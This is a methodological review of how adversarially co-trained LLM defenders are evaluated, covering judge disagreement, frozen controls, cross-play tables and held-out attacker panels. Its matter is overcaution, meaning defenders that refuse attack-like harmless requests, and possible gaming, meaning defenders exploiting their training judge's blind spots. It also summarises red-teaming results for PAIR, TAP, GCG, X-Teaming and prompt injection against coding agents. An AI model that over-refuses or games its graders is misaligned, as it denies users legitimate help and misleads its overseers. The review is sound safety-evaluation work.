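On HarmBench, Qwen3Guard labels 3 responses from DACE's defender as harmful, while GPT-4o labels 39. On WildJailbreak, DACE's ASR rises from 6.8% to 25.7% under either independent judge. Yu and colleagues say that the near-zero scores do not hold under a different judge.

The ranking of methods holds up much better. Across two base models, two independent judges and six measures of ASR, DACE beats MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons, ties in one and loses in one. These comparisons are not independent, because both judges score the same few training runs. The size of DACE's lead depends heavily on the judge. On WildJailbreak, the lead is 13 points under Qwen3Guard, 21 under WildGuard and 0.5 under GPT-4o, which is effectively a tie. The ranking of the weaker methods is less certain. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, Self-RedTeam lowers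 ASR from 36.3% to 23.7% under Qwen3Guard, but raises it from 25.3% to 28.3% under GPT-4o.

It is harder to tell how much of the change in level comes from learned blind spots. The HarmBench results suggest that they are not the main cause there. Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard, so it could not learn Qwen3Guard's mistakes, yet its scores under Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o differ by 14.7 points, compared with 11.3 for DACE, which trained with Qwen3Guard. The WildJailbreak results give more support to learned blind spots as a cause. Relative to the untrained model, Self-RedTeam's ASR falls by 34 to 39% under every judge, while DACE's falls by 90% under Qwen3Guard but only 70% under WildGuard and 61% under GPT-4o. MAGIC also trained with Qwen3Guard, and its ASR falls most under that judge too.

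Yu and colleagues attribute the HarmBench gap to GPT-4o's graded scale, which they say separates very safe defenders better than a yes-or-no verdict does. But their protocol, taken from Wen and colleagues, has GPT-4o score responses from 0 to 5 and counts only a 5 as a successful attack. If both judges scored the same responses, GPT-4o gave the highest possible harm score to at least 36 that Qwen3Guard labelled safe. A finer scale doesn't explain a disagreement this large. One of the judges must be wrong about many of these responses, and people would have to read them to determine which.

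The two judges' nearly identical rates before training (25.0% and 25.6%) may be partly a coincidence, since two judges can flag the same number of responses without flagging the same ones. Under a different evaluation protocol, GPT-4o gave the untrained model an ASR of 40.5% on the same 320 requests, so sharing a judge isn't enough to make two rates comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of success rates that do not measure the same thing.

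An independent judge can also give a better score. For DACE's Llama defender, ASR on WildJailbreak is 11.8% under Qwen3Guard, 12.0% under WildGuard and 4.8% under GPT-4o.

### Replacing the judge during training

Yu and colleagues trained one defender with WildGuard as the judge, then scored it with Qwen3Guard. This defender nearly matched the original on WildJailbreak, at 7.4%, and beat MAGIC on all six ASR measures. If the original defender's score had depended on mistakes peculiar to Qwen3Guard, a defender trained without it should have done much worse. This is good evidence that DACE's method does not depend on a particular judge, though it comes from a single run.

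It does not explain why WildGuard gave the original defender 25.7%. Scoring the new defender with WildGuard too would help explain this. A result near 25% would suggest that WildGuard is stricter about these responses, while one near 7% would suggest that each defender learns to satisfy the judge it trained with.

### An untrained model that appears to change

Test results would vary randomly even with a perfect judge. A frozen control measures that variation. It is a copy of the model that does not undergo the training but takes the same tests as the trained model. Because the copy never changes, any apparent gain or loss in its results is noise.

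In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this design to study self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics for three rounds and counted the problems it gained or lost the ability to solve. Their main measure is the number of losses divided by the number of gains, so a value above 1 means that losses outnumbered gains.

They first gave the frozen model the same 200 problems twice, taking one answer per problem each time at temperature 0. On the second run, it appeared to fail nine problems it had solved on the first and solve six it had failed, a loss-to-gain ratio of 1.5. Anyone who saw the same result for a trained model might have concluded that training was harming it.

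Much of this noise came from batching, which also makes exact replay harder. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of 200 verdicts flipped between two passes, compared with 4 when requests were sent one at a time. The remaining noise may come from other customers' requests on the same servers.

Sampling many answers to each problem worked better. Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least 59% were correct and unsolved if fewer than 41% were. A problem between those limits kept its previous status. On the same 200 problems, the frozen model now showed one loss and no gains.

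A frozen control can't measure variation between training runs, because it never trains. One method, which trains a model on the majority answer among its own samples, had ratios of 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 with three different seeds. The first seed alone would have suggested that the method adds more than it destroys, and either of the others would have suggested the reverse.

Of the study's tests, the refusal test is the closest to safety training. In an early version with 10 harmful requests, refusals fell by 10 percentage points after self-training. Xu and colleagues then wrote 50 requests, sampled four answers to each, and ran the test three times on the same saved checkpoints. For the majority-vote method, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, so a team with only that run could have reported that self-training damages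 safety.

The test used four answers to each of 50 requests. Answers to the same request tend to be similar, so these 200 answers carry much less information than answers to 200 separate requests would. Xu and colleagues calculate that the test was too small to reliably detect changes of less than about 11 points. They conclude that any real change is probably smaller than that, and they do not claim that self-training is safe. Detecting a smaller change would take more requests, since extra answers to the same 50 would add little.

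### Using a frozen control in co-training

*Phantom Gains* has no adversary, and most of its tests check mathematical answers with a program rather than a language model judge. Its figures come from one model family, so we can't use them to estimate how noisy a safety test is. The design still applies to safety tests, and so does the effect of batching, since those tests generate text with the same kind of software.

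If the frozen defender faces the live attacker at each checkpoint during co-training, the attack success rate against it may rise because the attacker has improved. That rise is a useful measure of the attacker's strength, but it isn't noise. To measure noise, the team should save a fixed set of attacks and test the frozen defender on that set at every checkpoint.

The team should also test the final defender several times, because noise depends on the ASR and the untrained model's noise would be a poor guide to the trained model's. With 2,000 independent prompts, random variation in the answers has a standard deviation of up to 1.0 point at an ASR of 70%, nearly twice the maximum at DACE's ASR of 6.8%.

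DACE's test for forgetting would benefit from a control, because some attacks in its archive succeeded only by luck and would fail if replayed, even against an unchanged defender. Replaying attacks from step 100 against the checkpoint from step 100 would show how much of the apparent improvement by the end of training comes from these lucky successes.

A frozen control misses errors that appear only when training changes the model's style. In *Phantom Gains*, a model that learned from a more verbose teacher began to exceed the length limit in 65.3% of its answers. The grader marked the unfinished answers wrong, which made the model appear to lose abilities. In safety tests, cutting answers short can make a model look safer than it is. In the protocol that Wen and colleagues follow, the judge sees only the first 512 tokens of each final answer, so it could miss harmful details if the defender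 learned to write longer introductions before them. The team should record how many responses it cuts off at each checkpoint, and judge a sample of them in full.

### A procedure for checking a result

The first step is to re-score the saved responses with a second judge that had no part in training, choosing checkpoints or setting thresholds. Both judges also need to score the untrained model, because they may have disagreed before training. This check catches scores that depend on the training judge, such as DACE's 6.8%. Breaking the results down by type of harm, and by topic for harmless prompts, can also reveal patterns that don't show up in an average.

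Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, and they often do. In Zhou's experiment, a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers produced by self-play. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some types of request on which judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

Next, have people label a sample of the responses without knowing which defender wrote them or what the judges decided. The sample must include responses that the judge called safe. If the judge flags a share q of all responses, and people find harm in a share a of the flagged ones and a share b of the others, then the estimated true ASR is

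qa + (1 − q)b.

For DACE on WildJailbreak, q is 6.8% under Qwen3Guard. If people agreed with 90% of the flagged verdicts and found harm in 10% of the unflagged responses, the ASR would be about 15%, with most of it coming from unflagged responses. If people read 200 unflagged responses and found no harm, they could be 95% confident that b is below about 1.5%. Supporting a claim as low as 0.05% would take about 6,000 unflagged responses, all without harm. Reading every response on which the two judges disagree is also worthwhile, since there may be only a few dozen.

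The results of human checks depend on which responses people read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it measures false alarms but gives little information about misses. By its counts, people found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) harmful. It also found that other judges did little better than chance, but only on this difficult selection, which leaves out the many obvious refusals a judge would get right.

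The team should also keep the sample separate from any examples it used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns AI agents that improve themselves, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

The next step is to run the frozen control several times on the fixed attacks. This catches apparent changes that come from sampling, batching or a test that is too small, as in the refusal test. One repeat isn't enough to estimate the noise reliably. For one of their measures, Xu and colleagues found no false gains in a single frozen comparison, but an average rate of 5.8% over 110 comparisons. With four evaluations of the frozen model, the estimate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. They needed nine evaluations to bring the estimate reliably within two percentage points of the value from all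 eleven. A simple ASR may need fewer. If several training runs begin from the same defender, the test at the start of each run already provides one frozen evaluation.

Finally, a team should fix the judge's exact model and settings and record them before the first test. It can save the weights of an open judge such as WildGuard. For a judge behind a company's interface, it should use a dated version where one exists. Wen and colleagues list theirs only as "gpt-4o", which doesn't identify the version. The record should also include the judge's instructions, the score that counts as a success and the length at which responses are cut. Without such a record, scores from different judges can end up in the same table. For example, DACE's main table of Qwen3Guard scores includes MAGIC's published Llama results, which came from WildGuard.

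Pinning the judge's version prevents a change in the judge from being mistaken for a change in the defender. Since a company may still alter or withdraw a model, the team should keep a few hundred responses with their original verdicts and resubmit them to the judge before each new round of testing. Judging the set twice on the first day shows how many verdicts flip by chance. If many more flip in a later round, the judge has probably changed, and the team should re-score the older defenders before comparing them with new ones.

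## Comparing models trained against different attackers

ASR during co-training depends on both the attacker and the defender, and both are changing. A low ASR may mean that the defender is robust or that the attacker is weak, so it cannot be used to rank defenders that trained against different attackers. When Yu and colleagues tested each DACE attacker on the defender from the same round, ASR on HarmBench stayed between 1.56% and 3.44% (5 to 11 of 320 requests) throughout training. Tests against fixed opponents showed that both models were improving, but ASR could have stayed just as flat if neither had improved.

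Cross-play separates the two explanations. It tests each defender against attackers from other runs, other methods or other stages of training.

### Reading a cross-play table

Suppose methods A and B each produce an attacker and a defender, and a team tests every attacker against every defender. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented figures | Attacker A | Attacker B | Average | Worst case |
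|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Defender B | 12% | 5% | 8.5% | 12% |

The defenders tie at 5% against their own attackers, but Defender B does better on average and in the worst case. Each column shows results against one attacker, and the defender that trained with that attacker does better, so a table with only two attackers gives each defender one favourable test and one unfavourable one.

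The gap between 30% and 12% may exist because attacker B is stronger than attacker A, not because defender B is more robust than defender A. Suppose attacker B succeeds 60% of the time against the untrained model and attacker A succeeds 24% of the time. Each defender has then halved the success rate of the unfamiliar attacker, and the gap comes entirely from the attackers. Every cross-play table should therefore have a row for the untrained model.

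The average also depends on which attackers the team includes. Adding four near-copies of attacker A would change the averages to 9.2% for defender A and 10.8% for defender B, which reverses the ranking. The worst cases would stay at 30% and 12%. The worst case is the better measure if a real attacker can choose among methods. However, it is noisier because it comes from a single cell of the table, and it tends to rise as the team adds attackers.

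With three methods, there may be no consistent ranking at all. These figures are also invented.

| Invented figures | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Defender B | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Defender C | 10% | 30% | 5% |

One method beats another here if its defender has the lower ASR when each faces the other's attacker. By this definition, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time with an ASR of 10% against 30%, so no ranking fits all three results. The three defenders also have the same average ASR (15%) and the same worst case (30%). This could happen if each attacker specialises in one style of attack and each defender has practised against only one rival's style. If C were published first, then B, then A, and each paper compared its method only with the previous one, readers would see two improvements in a row, although the oldest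 method beats the newest. Testing against a fourth attacker would probably separate the methods, but their order would depend on which attacker the team chose.

### Cross-play between stages of one run

In a smaller self-play experiment that preceded GPT-Red, the attacker's success rate against a learning defender repeatedly rose and fell. During the dips, the attacker could have been losing skills or the defender could have been learning to resist. Wallace and colleagues tested successive attacker checkpoints against earlier and later defender checkpoints, on a task where the attacker tries to make the defender break higher-priority instructions. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender, and early attackers were poor against all of them, which suggests that the dips came from the defender learning to resist. The team also trained attackers without a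 learning defender, and these did well mainly against the model they had trained against.

DACE's checkpoints show the same pattern. ASR rose with the attacker's round against any fixed defender and fell with the defender's round against any fixed attacker. It never exceeded 1.88% when the attacker came from an earlier round than the defender. These percentages come from small counts, so any single change between rounds could easily be noise.

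Wen and colleagues made a similar grid for MAGIC. The attacker improved early and then progressed more and more slowly, which they describe as reaching an equilibrium. Progress would also level off if the attacker were getting weaker, and Yu and colleagues found that MAGIC's attacker lost most of its strength against models from outside the training run in the second half of training. Claiming an equilibrium therefore requires testing the attacker on such models.

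### Cross-play between methods

Yu and colleagues also tested the final attackers from MAGIC and DACE against both defenders. The attackers rewrote 600 plain harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, and GPT-4o was the judge.

| Defender | Untrained attacker | MAGIC's attacker | DACE's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10.50% | 3.83% | 16.33% |
| DACE | 10.33% | 3.67% | 5.33% |

When each defender faces its own attacker, the attack success rate is 3.83% for MAGIC and 5.33% for DACE. MAGIC's rate is lower because its attacker is weaker. Cross-play reverses the ranking, since DACE's attacker succeeds three times as often against MAGIC's defender as against DACE's.

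The table is still weaker evidence for DACE's defender than it appears. That defender's lead comes entirely from the last column, where it faces the attacker it trained with. The untrained attacker, which trained with neither defender, succeeded 63 times against MAGIC's defender and 62 times against DACE's. MAGIC's attacker also did about equally well against both, but it is too weak to show much about either. A strong attacker that neither defender trained against would be a better test.

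La Malfa and colleagues' tournament has a different problem. They set attackers from their separate-adapter method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), against Self-RedTeam defenders, and Self-RedTeam attackers against ABS defenders, using 100 harmful requests. ABS attackers succeeded 17% of the time with models of 3 billion parameters and 18% with 7 billion, while Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Self-RedTeam's defender is "markedly more permissive".

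But the ABS attackers were also about two to three times as successful as Self-RedTeam's against the same untrained model. Assuming that model was the same size as the defenders, Self-RedTeam's larger defender cut the ABS attacker's success rate by a quarter (from 24% to 18%), and the larger ABS defender cut the Self-RedTeam attacker's by a third (from 9% to 6%). The test used 100 requests, too few to tell from these reductions which defender is better.

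In the same paper's fixed tests at 7 billion parameters, ABS and Self-RedTeam have the same ASR on HarmBench's adversarial prompts (15.6%), and ABS is slightly worse on WildJailbreak (75.6% against 72.6%). The tournament gap at that size is therefore probably mostly due to the difference between attackers. At 3 billion, ABS is clearly better on WildJailbreak (72.1% against 88.5%), so its smaller defender probably is more robust. Also testing each attacker on its own method's defender would complete the table and allow a comparison under the same attacker.

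Attacks written for one defender, including GPT-Red's, do not always work on another, so a cross-play table built from saved attacks tends to make every defender except the original target look more robust than it is. A team can avoid this by letting each attacker write new attacks against each defender, with the same number of attempts and the same access to the defender's responses.

### Fixed public prompts

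The easiest common opponent to use is a published set of attack prompts. Two teams can use the same file, and a third can repeat both tests. It is also the easiest test for a defender to prepare for in advance. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC, DACE and AdvGame all took their starting prompts from WildJailbreak, and their papers all report ASR on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. Paulus and colleagues also used 256 adversarial harmful prompts from the collection to monitor AdvGame's training.

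Bullwinkel and colleagues took AdvGRPO's harmful objectives from a different collection, AdvBench, so WildJailbreak may be a less familiar test for their defender. This could partly explain why AdvGRPO's best defender has an ASR of 21.2% on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.5% for AdvGame, even though both score 4.7% on HarmBench. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because AdvGame also does much better on DAN, which neither team used for training.

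Fixed prompts also do not change in response to the defender. Wallace and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues both cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which found that defences that pass static tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

DACE's 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender fits that description. Its ASR is 0.0% on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts and 0.6% on DAN, but 33.4% against TAP, which keeps rewriting a request based on the defender's answers, and 79.1% against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. Part of the difference comes from how the tests count successes. X-Teaming tries ten strategies per request and counts the request if any of them works, and 37.5% of the individual strategies succeeded. The tests also use different judges. Even so, the low static scores don't mean that attacks on this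 defender rarely work.

### A panel of held-out attackers

A team can instead run several attack programs live against every defender, choosing programs that none of the defenders trained with. Paulus and colleagues did this on HarmBench with PAIR, TAP and GCG. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite requests, while GCG uses the defender's weights to search for character strings, which need not be readable. The last column gives the result for AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten attempts at each request.

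| Qwen2.5-7B defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP but slightly worse against GCG. With AdvGame's own attacker left out, AdvGame has the better average (14.2% versus 33.6%) and the better worst case (25.3% versus 40.3%), but the two defenders would have looked about equal on a panel consisting only of GCG. Paulus and colleagues state that they designed AdvGame to resist readable attacks. A panel should include at least one kind of attack that the method was not designed for, because otherwise the choice of panel can decide the result.

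A panel also gives a fairer comparison of DACE and MAGIC than their own attackers do. On the same Qwen model, DACE has a lower ASR than MAGIC against all five outside programs that Yu and colleagues report. Its lead is 12 points against AutoDAN-Turbo and 7.5 against PAIR, but only one to two points against the other three, which could be chance with 320 requests. These results support a real advantage for DACE, though a smaller one against attackers in general than its 11-point lead in cross-play against its own attacker might suggest.

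Tests that use the same attack program can differ in their settings and results. PAIR succeeded against Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter defender 18.5% of the time in the original paper by Liu and colleagues, 31.9% in Wen and colleagues' test and 37.2% in Paulus and colleagues'. Programs like PAIR have settings for the number of attempts and for the model that writes the attacks, and the three teams did not all use the same judge. Anyone who reports a panel should give these settings and run every defender through the same installation.

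### A new attacker for each defender

The most demanding option is to train a new attacker against each finished defender, with the same budget for each. This comes closest to measuring how well a determined attacker could do against a particular model, which is what matters for deployment. It also removes the advantage a defender has against the attacker it was trained with, since every attacker is new.

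A weak attacker may not reveal a difference between two defenders. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 the same ten tasks, which involved stealing data from a coding agent. The two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Two defenders that differed only in their resistance to harder attacks would therefore look equal if tested with GPT-5.5.

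This option is also risky, because training an attacker can fail by chance, just as training a defender can, and a failed run looks exactly like a robust defender. The risk is greatest when the attacker starts out weak because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. GRPO provides no learning signal when all the attacks in a group are equally unsuccessful, so a new attacker trained with it might never start to improve against a strong defender.

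A team can reduce this risk by first training one attacker against a model unrelated to either defender, then training a separate copy of that attacker against each defender. It should do several runs per defender and compare the strongest attackers. Each defender needs the same number of runs, since the best of five will usually beat the best of two. The budget should cover training steps, calls to the defender and attempts in the final test. Plotting ASR against the number of attempts is better than giving one figure, because one defender may do better against a few attempts but worse against many.

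Training new attackers takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with a panel of existing attackers and train new ones only against the leading defenders. Fixed prompts are still useful as a quick check that other teams can repeat. Tests whose items change over time are another option, but they have their own difficulties.

### How independent the tests of GPT-5.6 are

GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which also supplies most of its tests. The weaker attacks are used for training and the stronger ones for testing, so no attack appears in both sets. But because GPT-Red generated both, GPT-5.6 might have learned to recognise patterns particular to GPT-Red's attacks.

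To guard against this, OpenAI held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search and calling a developer's functions, and all of agentic coding, to test whether resistance carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Much of it does. Wallace and colleagues also ran GPT-Red afresh against each model since GPT-5.3, letting it query the model and revise its attacks, in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. The average ASR fell with each generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's protections outside the model were switched off, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

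Running the attacker afresh gives much stronger evidence than replaying saved attacks. But the comparison between generations still favours GPT-5.6, because it trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while the earlier models trained at most on attacks from weaker precursors. The fall in ASR therefore reflects both greater general robustness and greater familiarity with this attacker. The same applies to the largest gain that Wallace and colleagues report, which is on attacks containing text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red generated these attacks too, and the two models differ in much more than their exposure to it.

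Attacks written by people test GPT-5.6 independently of GPT-Red. It resisted every attack in the competition's dataset; one apparent success turned out to be a grading error. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist only GPT-Red's style of attack. However, people wrote those attacks against earlier models, so the dataset is a static test, with no attacks adapted to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's evidence covers an adaptive attacker that GPT-5.6 had trained against and human attackers who could not adapt to GPT-5.6. It lacks a test with an adaptive attacker unrelated to GPT-Red, such as a group of people with live access, or a model trained from different starting weights against GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, with the same budget for each. If GPT-5.6's lead over GPT-5.5 stayed about the same against such an attacker, familiarity with GPT-Red would explain little of it.

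### What happens to a copied baseline

Researchers often copy a competing method's scores from an earlier paper instead of testing it again. One example of how this can go wrong is Self-RedTeam's attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak for the Qwen2.5-7B defender.

| Paper | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | Relative reduction | Source of the Self-RedTeam figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Self-RedTeam) | 86.4% | 48.9% | 43% | Own test, average of three runs |
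| Paulus and colleagues (AdvGame) | 69.6% | 41.1% | 41% | Released model, tested again |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues (AdvGRPO) | 85.9% | 41.1% | 52% | Copied from the AdvGame paper |
| Wen and colleagues (MAGIC) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 37% | Released model, tested again |
| Yu and colleagues (DACE) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 37% | Copied from the MAGIC paper |
| La Malfa and colleagues (ABS) | 89.7% | 72.6% | 19% | Own test |

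Much of the variation comes from the choice of judge. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard, Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard. But each paper measured both of its figures in the same way, and the three agree fairly well on the relative reduction. La Malfa and colleagues found less than half as much improvement as Liu and colleagues did.

The AdvGRPO paper's table combines ASRs measured on two scales. It lists 85.9% for the untrained model, far above the 69.6% in the AdvGame paper, so Bullwinkel and colleagues evidently tested that model themselves, using the classifiers that each benchmark recommends. They copied Self-RedTeam's 41.1%, which was judged by GPT-4o. Comparing 85.9% with 41.1% suggests that Self-RedTeam halves ASR, a larger reduction than its own paper reports. On the classifiers' stricter scale, Self-RedTeam would probably score around 49%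 or higher, so the table understates AdvGRPO's lead over it. The table may also exaggerate AdvGame's lead over AdvGRPO, because GPT-4o judged AdvGame's 8.5% too.

The mismatch distorts the results for harmless requests more. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO answers more of the harmless prompts in XSTest than Self-RedTeam and AdvGame do, but they copied the figures for those two methods from the AdvGame paper. The untrained model there answers only 82.4% of the prompts, compared with 95.6% in the AdvGRPO paper. Measured against the 82.4%, Self-RedTeam lost nothing, at 82.8%, and AdvGame lost about one point, at 81.2%. Self-RedTeam seems to have become much less helpful only when its score is set against the 95.6%. AdvGRPO does stay close to its own untrained model, at 93.6 to 95.6%, but the copied figures are not evidence that the other two methods do worse.

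DACE's comparison is more consistent for the Qwen models. Yu and colleagues followed MAGIC's evaluation protocol and argue that the earlier results therefore don't need to be rerun. That is reasonable, though they could have checked it by testing the untrained model again. Every figure for the untrained model in their main safety table matches the one in the MAGIC paper, so they appear to have copied those as well. For Llama-3.1-8B, they copied Self-RedTeam's 21.4% from Wen and colleagues, who had taken it directly from Liu and colleagues and placed it beside their own Qwen3Guard scores.

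For this defender, all six papers find that Self-RedTeam lowers ASR on WildJailbreak. AdvGame, MAGIC and DACE also beat it on most measures of ASR, and that conclusion holds because the margins are wide and each comparison uses a single judge. ABS is only about level with Self-RedTeam at this size. Closer comparisons, such as AdvGRPO's with AdvGame, need a new test of both released models. If a team has to copy a score, it should first test the untrained model and compare its score with the source paper's. If the two differ by 16 points, as they do here, the team should not put the copied scores in the same table as its own.

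### Refusals of harmless requests

Paulus and colleagues could not use a released Self-RedTeam model for Llama, so they trained one with the public code. Its ASR on WildJailbreak was 11.5%, about half the 21.4% reported in the original paper. It answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which resemble attacks, compared with 93.6% in the original paper. The two papers used different judges, but the retrained model may well have looked safer partly because it refused more. AdvGame's own Llama defender has a lower ASR, 6.4%, and answers 69.9% of the harmless prompts.

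A defender that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, and real defenders can come close to refusing everything. Liu and colleagues tested another defence, LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful responses. On Llama, it also cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

ASR and a single test of harmless requests may not be enough to compare defenders. Wen and colleagues trained a defender on plain harmful prompts without an attacker. Its ASR on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, better than full MAGIC's 19.8%, and it also did better than MAGIC on XSTest, answering 99.6% of the plainly worded harmless prompts. But when harmless prompts were worded like attacks, it answered only 49.6%, compared with 96.8% for MAGIC. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack.

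Papers should therefore report ASR beside the share of harmless requests answered, for both plain and attack-like wording, and test both in the same way. If one defender is safer and the other more helpful, the team can look for checkpoints from the two runs that answer the same share of harmless requests, say 95%, and compare their ASR. For prompt injections, finishing the user's original task is the equivalent of answering a harmless request.

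## What research on changing benchmarks has found

Researchers who tested language models ran into similar problems years before anyone co-trained an attacker and a defender. Models reached top scores on fixed tests within about a year but still failed on simple examples. Some researchers therefore paid people to write new items that the best current model got wrong, trained a better model on those items, and repeated the process. A test that changes in this way is called a dynamic benchmark.

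### People as the attacker

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, developed the method for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. A writer received a passage and a target answer, then wrote a statement meant to make the model choose a different answer. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked that the target answer was right. The team built each round's test only from confirmed model errors, trained a new model on the collected data, and used that model in the next round.

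Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second. In the third round, which used more varied passages, they were 8.6% overall and 6.9% on Wikipedia passages. Nie and colleagues interpret a falling error rate as a sign of a better model if the writers' skill and the passages' difficulty stay constant. The first condition doesn't hold in co-training, because the attacker keeps learning.

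Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the method into a public platform and addressed the objection that scores on a changing test are hard to compare. They noted that researchers had coped with the same problem in an annual translation contest. They recommended testing each model on every past round and on good fixed tests, because models may lose what they learned in earlier rounds if the people writing examples concentrate on the latest weakness. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, added a system that runs submitted models itself instead of accepting scores from their developers, so old models can be run on new tests. Similarly, a team that saves a defender's weights can test that defender against attacks written later.

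### Bias against the model in the loop

Items that people write to defeat one model are unusually hard for that model and related models. The *Adversarial NLI* results below compare two models of the time, BERT and the generally stronger RoBERTa. Guessing would score 33% on the adversarial rounds.

| Model | Ordinary NLI test | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training data | 91.3% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
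| RoBERTa, target of round 2 | 92.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| BERT, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 90.9% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa, target of round 3 | 92.9% | 44.3% | 20.4% |

The last two models, BERT and RoBERTa, are level on round 2, and RoBERTa is better on the ordinary test. On round 3, which writers aimed at RoBERTa, it scores 13 points lower than BERT. In both rounds, the writers faced a randomly chosen member of a group of RoBERTa models that differed in their seeds. This didn't prevent the gap, evidently because the writers found weaknesses that the whole group shared.

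Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the bias with 18 adversary models. They took four existing datasets and used an algorithm to remove the items that were easy for a given adversary. A tested model that came from the same pretrained model as the adversary usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The ranking of models unrelated to the adversary also changed depending on which adversary was used. On one dataset, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The filtered scores were so close together that a few items could change the order.

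The filter also kept a larger share of the items that human labellers had disagreed on. A safety test that keeps only successful attacks could similarly fill up with responses that only some people consider harmful.

Using adversaries from several model families should reduce the bias. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) discusses going further and pretraining new models on different data, so that their mistakes overlap less with the adversary's. Chang and colleagues' work on jailbreaks suggests this matters for safety too, since models from one pretraining run had almost the same weaknesses. If a team collects attacks against an untrained Qwen model, the bias should affect two defenders trained from that model about equally, but collecting them against one of the finished defenders puts that defender at a disadvantage.

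### Adversarial items as training data

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned writers either to write questions that would fool one of two models or to write ordinary questions about the same passages. They trained models on equal amounts of each kind of data, ten times per experiment. Adversarial data helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa answered 21.9% of one such set exactly right after training on adversarial data, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary data. But on 12 datasets from other sources, ordinary data usually worked better, and for BERT the advantage was significant on nine of them.

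The team also found that training on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions usually worked better than training only on the questions that had fooled the model. This is a reason to save failed attacks as well as successful ones for retraining.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of collecting training data over 20 rounds, using ten passages. One group of writers tried to fool a model that the team retrained after each round, another tried to fool a model that stayed fixed, and a third wrote without a model. Data written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on data from the group facing the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on data written without a model, on a test that experts also wrote without a model. It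 also beat the model trained on data from the group facing the fixed model.

This result agrees with the co-training experiments in which a learning attacker produced a better defender than a frozen one. But the test used the same ten passages as the training data, and the advantage disappeared on two outside tests. The team also collected each kind of data only once. Its five seeds per model varied only the training, so they don't measure how much the result would change with different writers.

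*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) provides encouraging evidence for retraining a model on attacks aimed at another model. The researchers collected questions aimed at three models of increasing strength. RoBERTa learned almost as much from questions aimed at the weakest model as from questions aimed at RoBERTa itself. On questions it had previously failed, it scored 39.9 for overlap with the right answer after training on questions aimed at the weakest model, and 41.0 after training on questions aimed at itself.

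### A mathematical model of repeated collection

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether such rounds can keep improving models indefinitely. Their analysis starts with an initial dataset and a fixed distribution D of all the cases that matter, each with a right answer. In each round, developers train a classifier whose error rate on the current dataset is at most ε. Annotators then find errors the classifier makes on D, in proportion to how common they are. The next dataset gives equal weight to the initial data and to each past round's errors. After the last round, the final model combines all the classifiers' predictions by vote.

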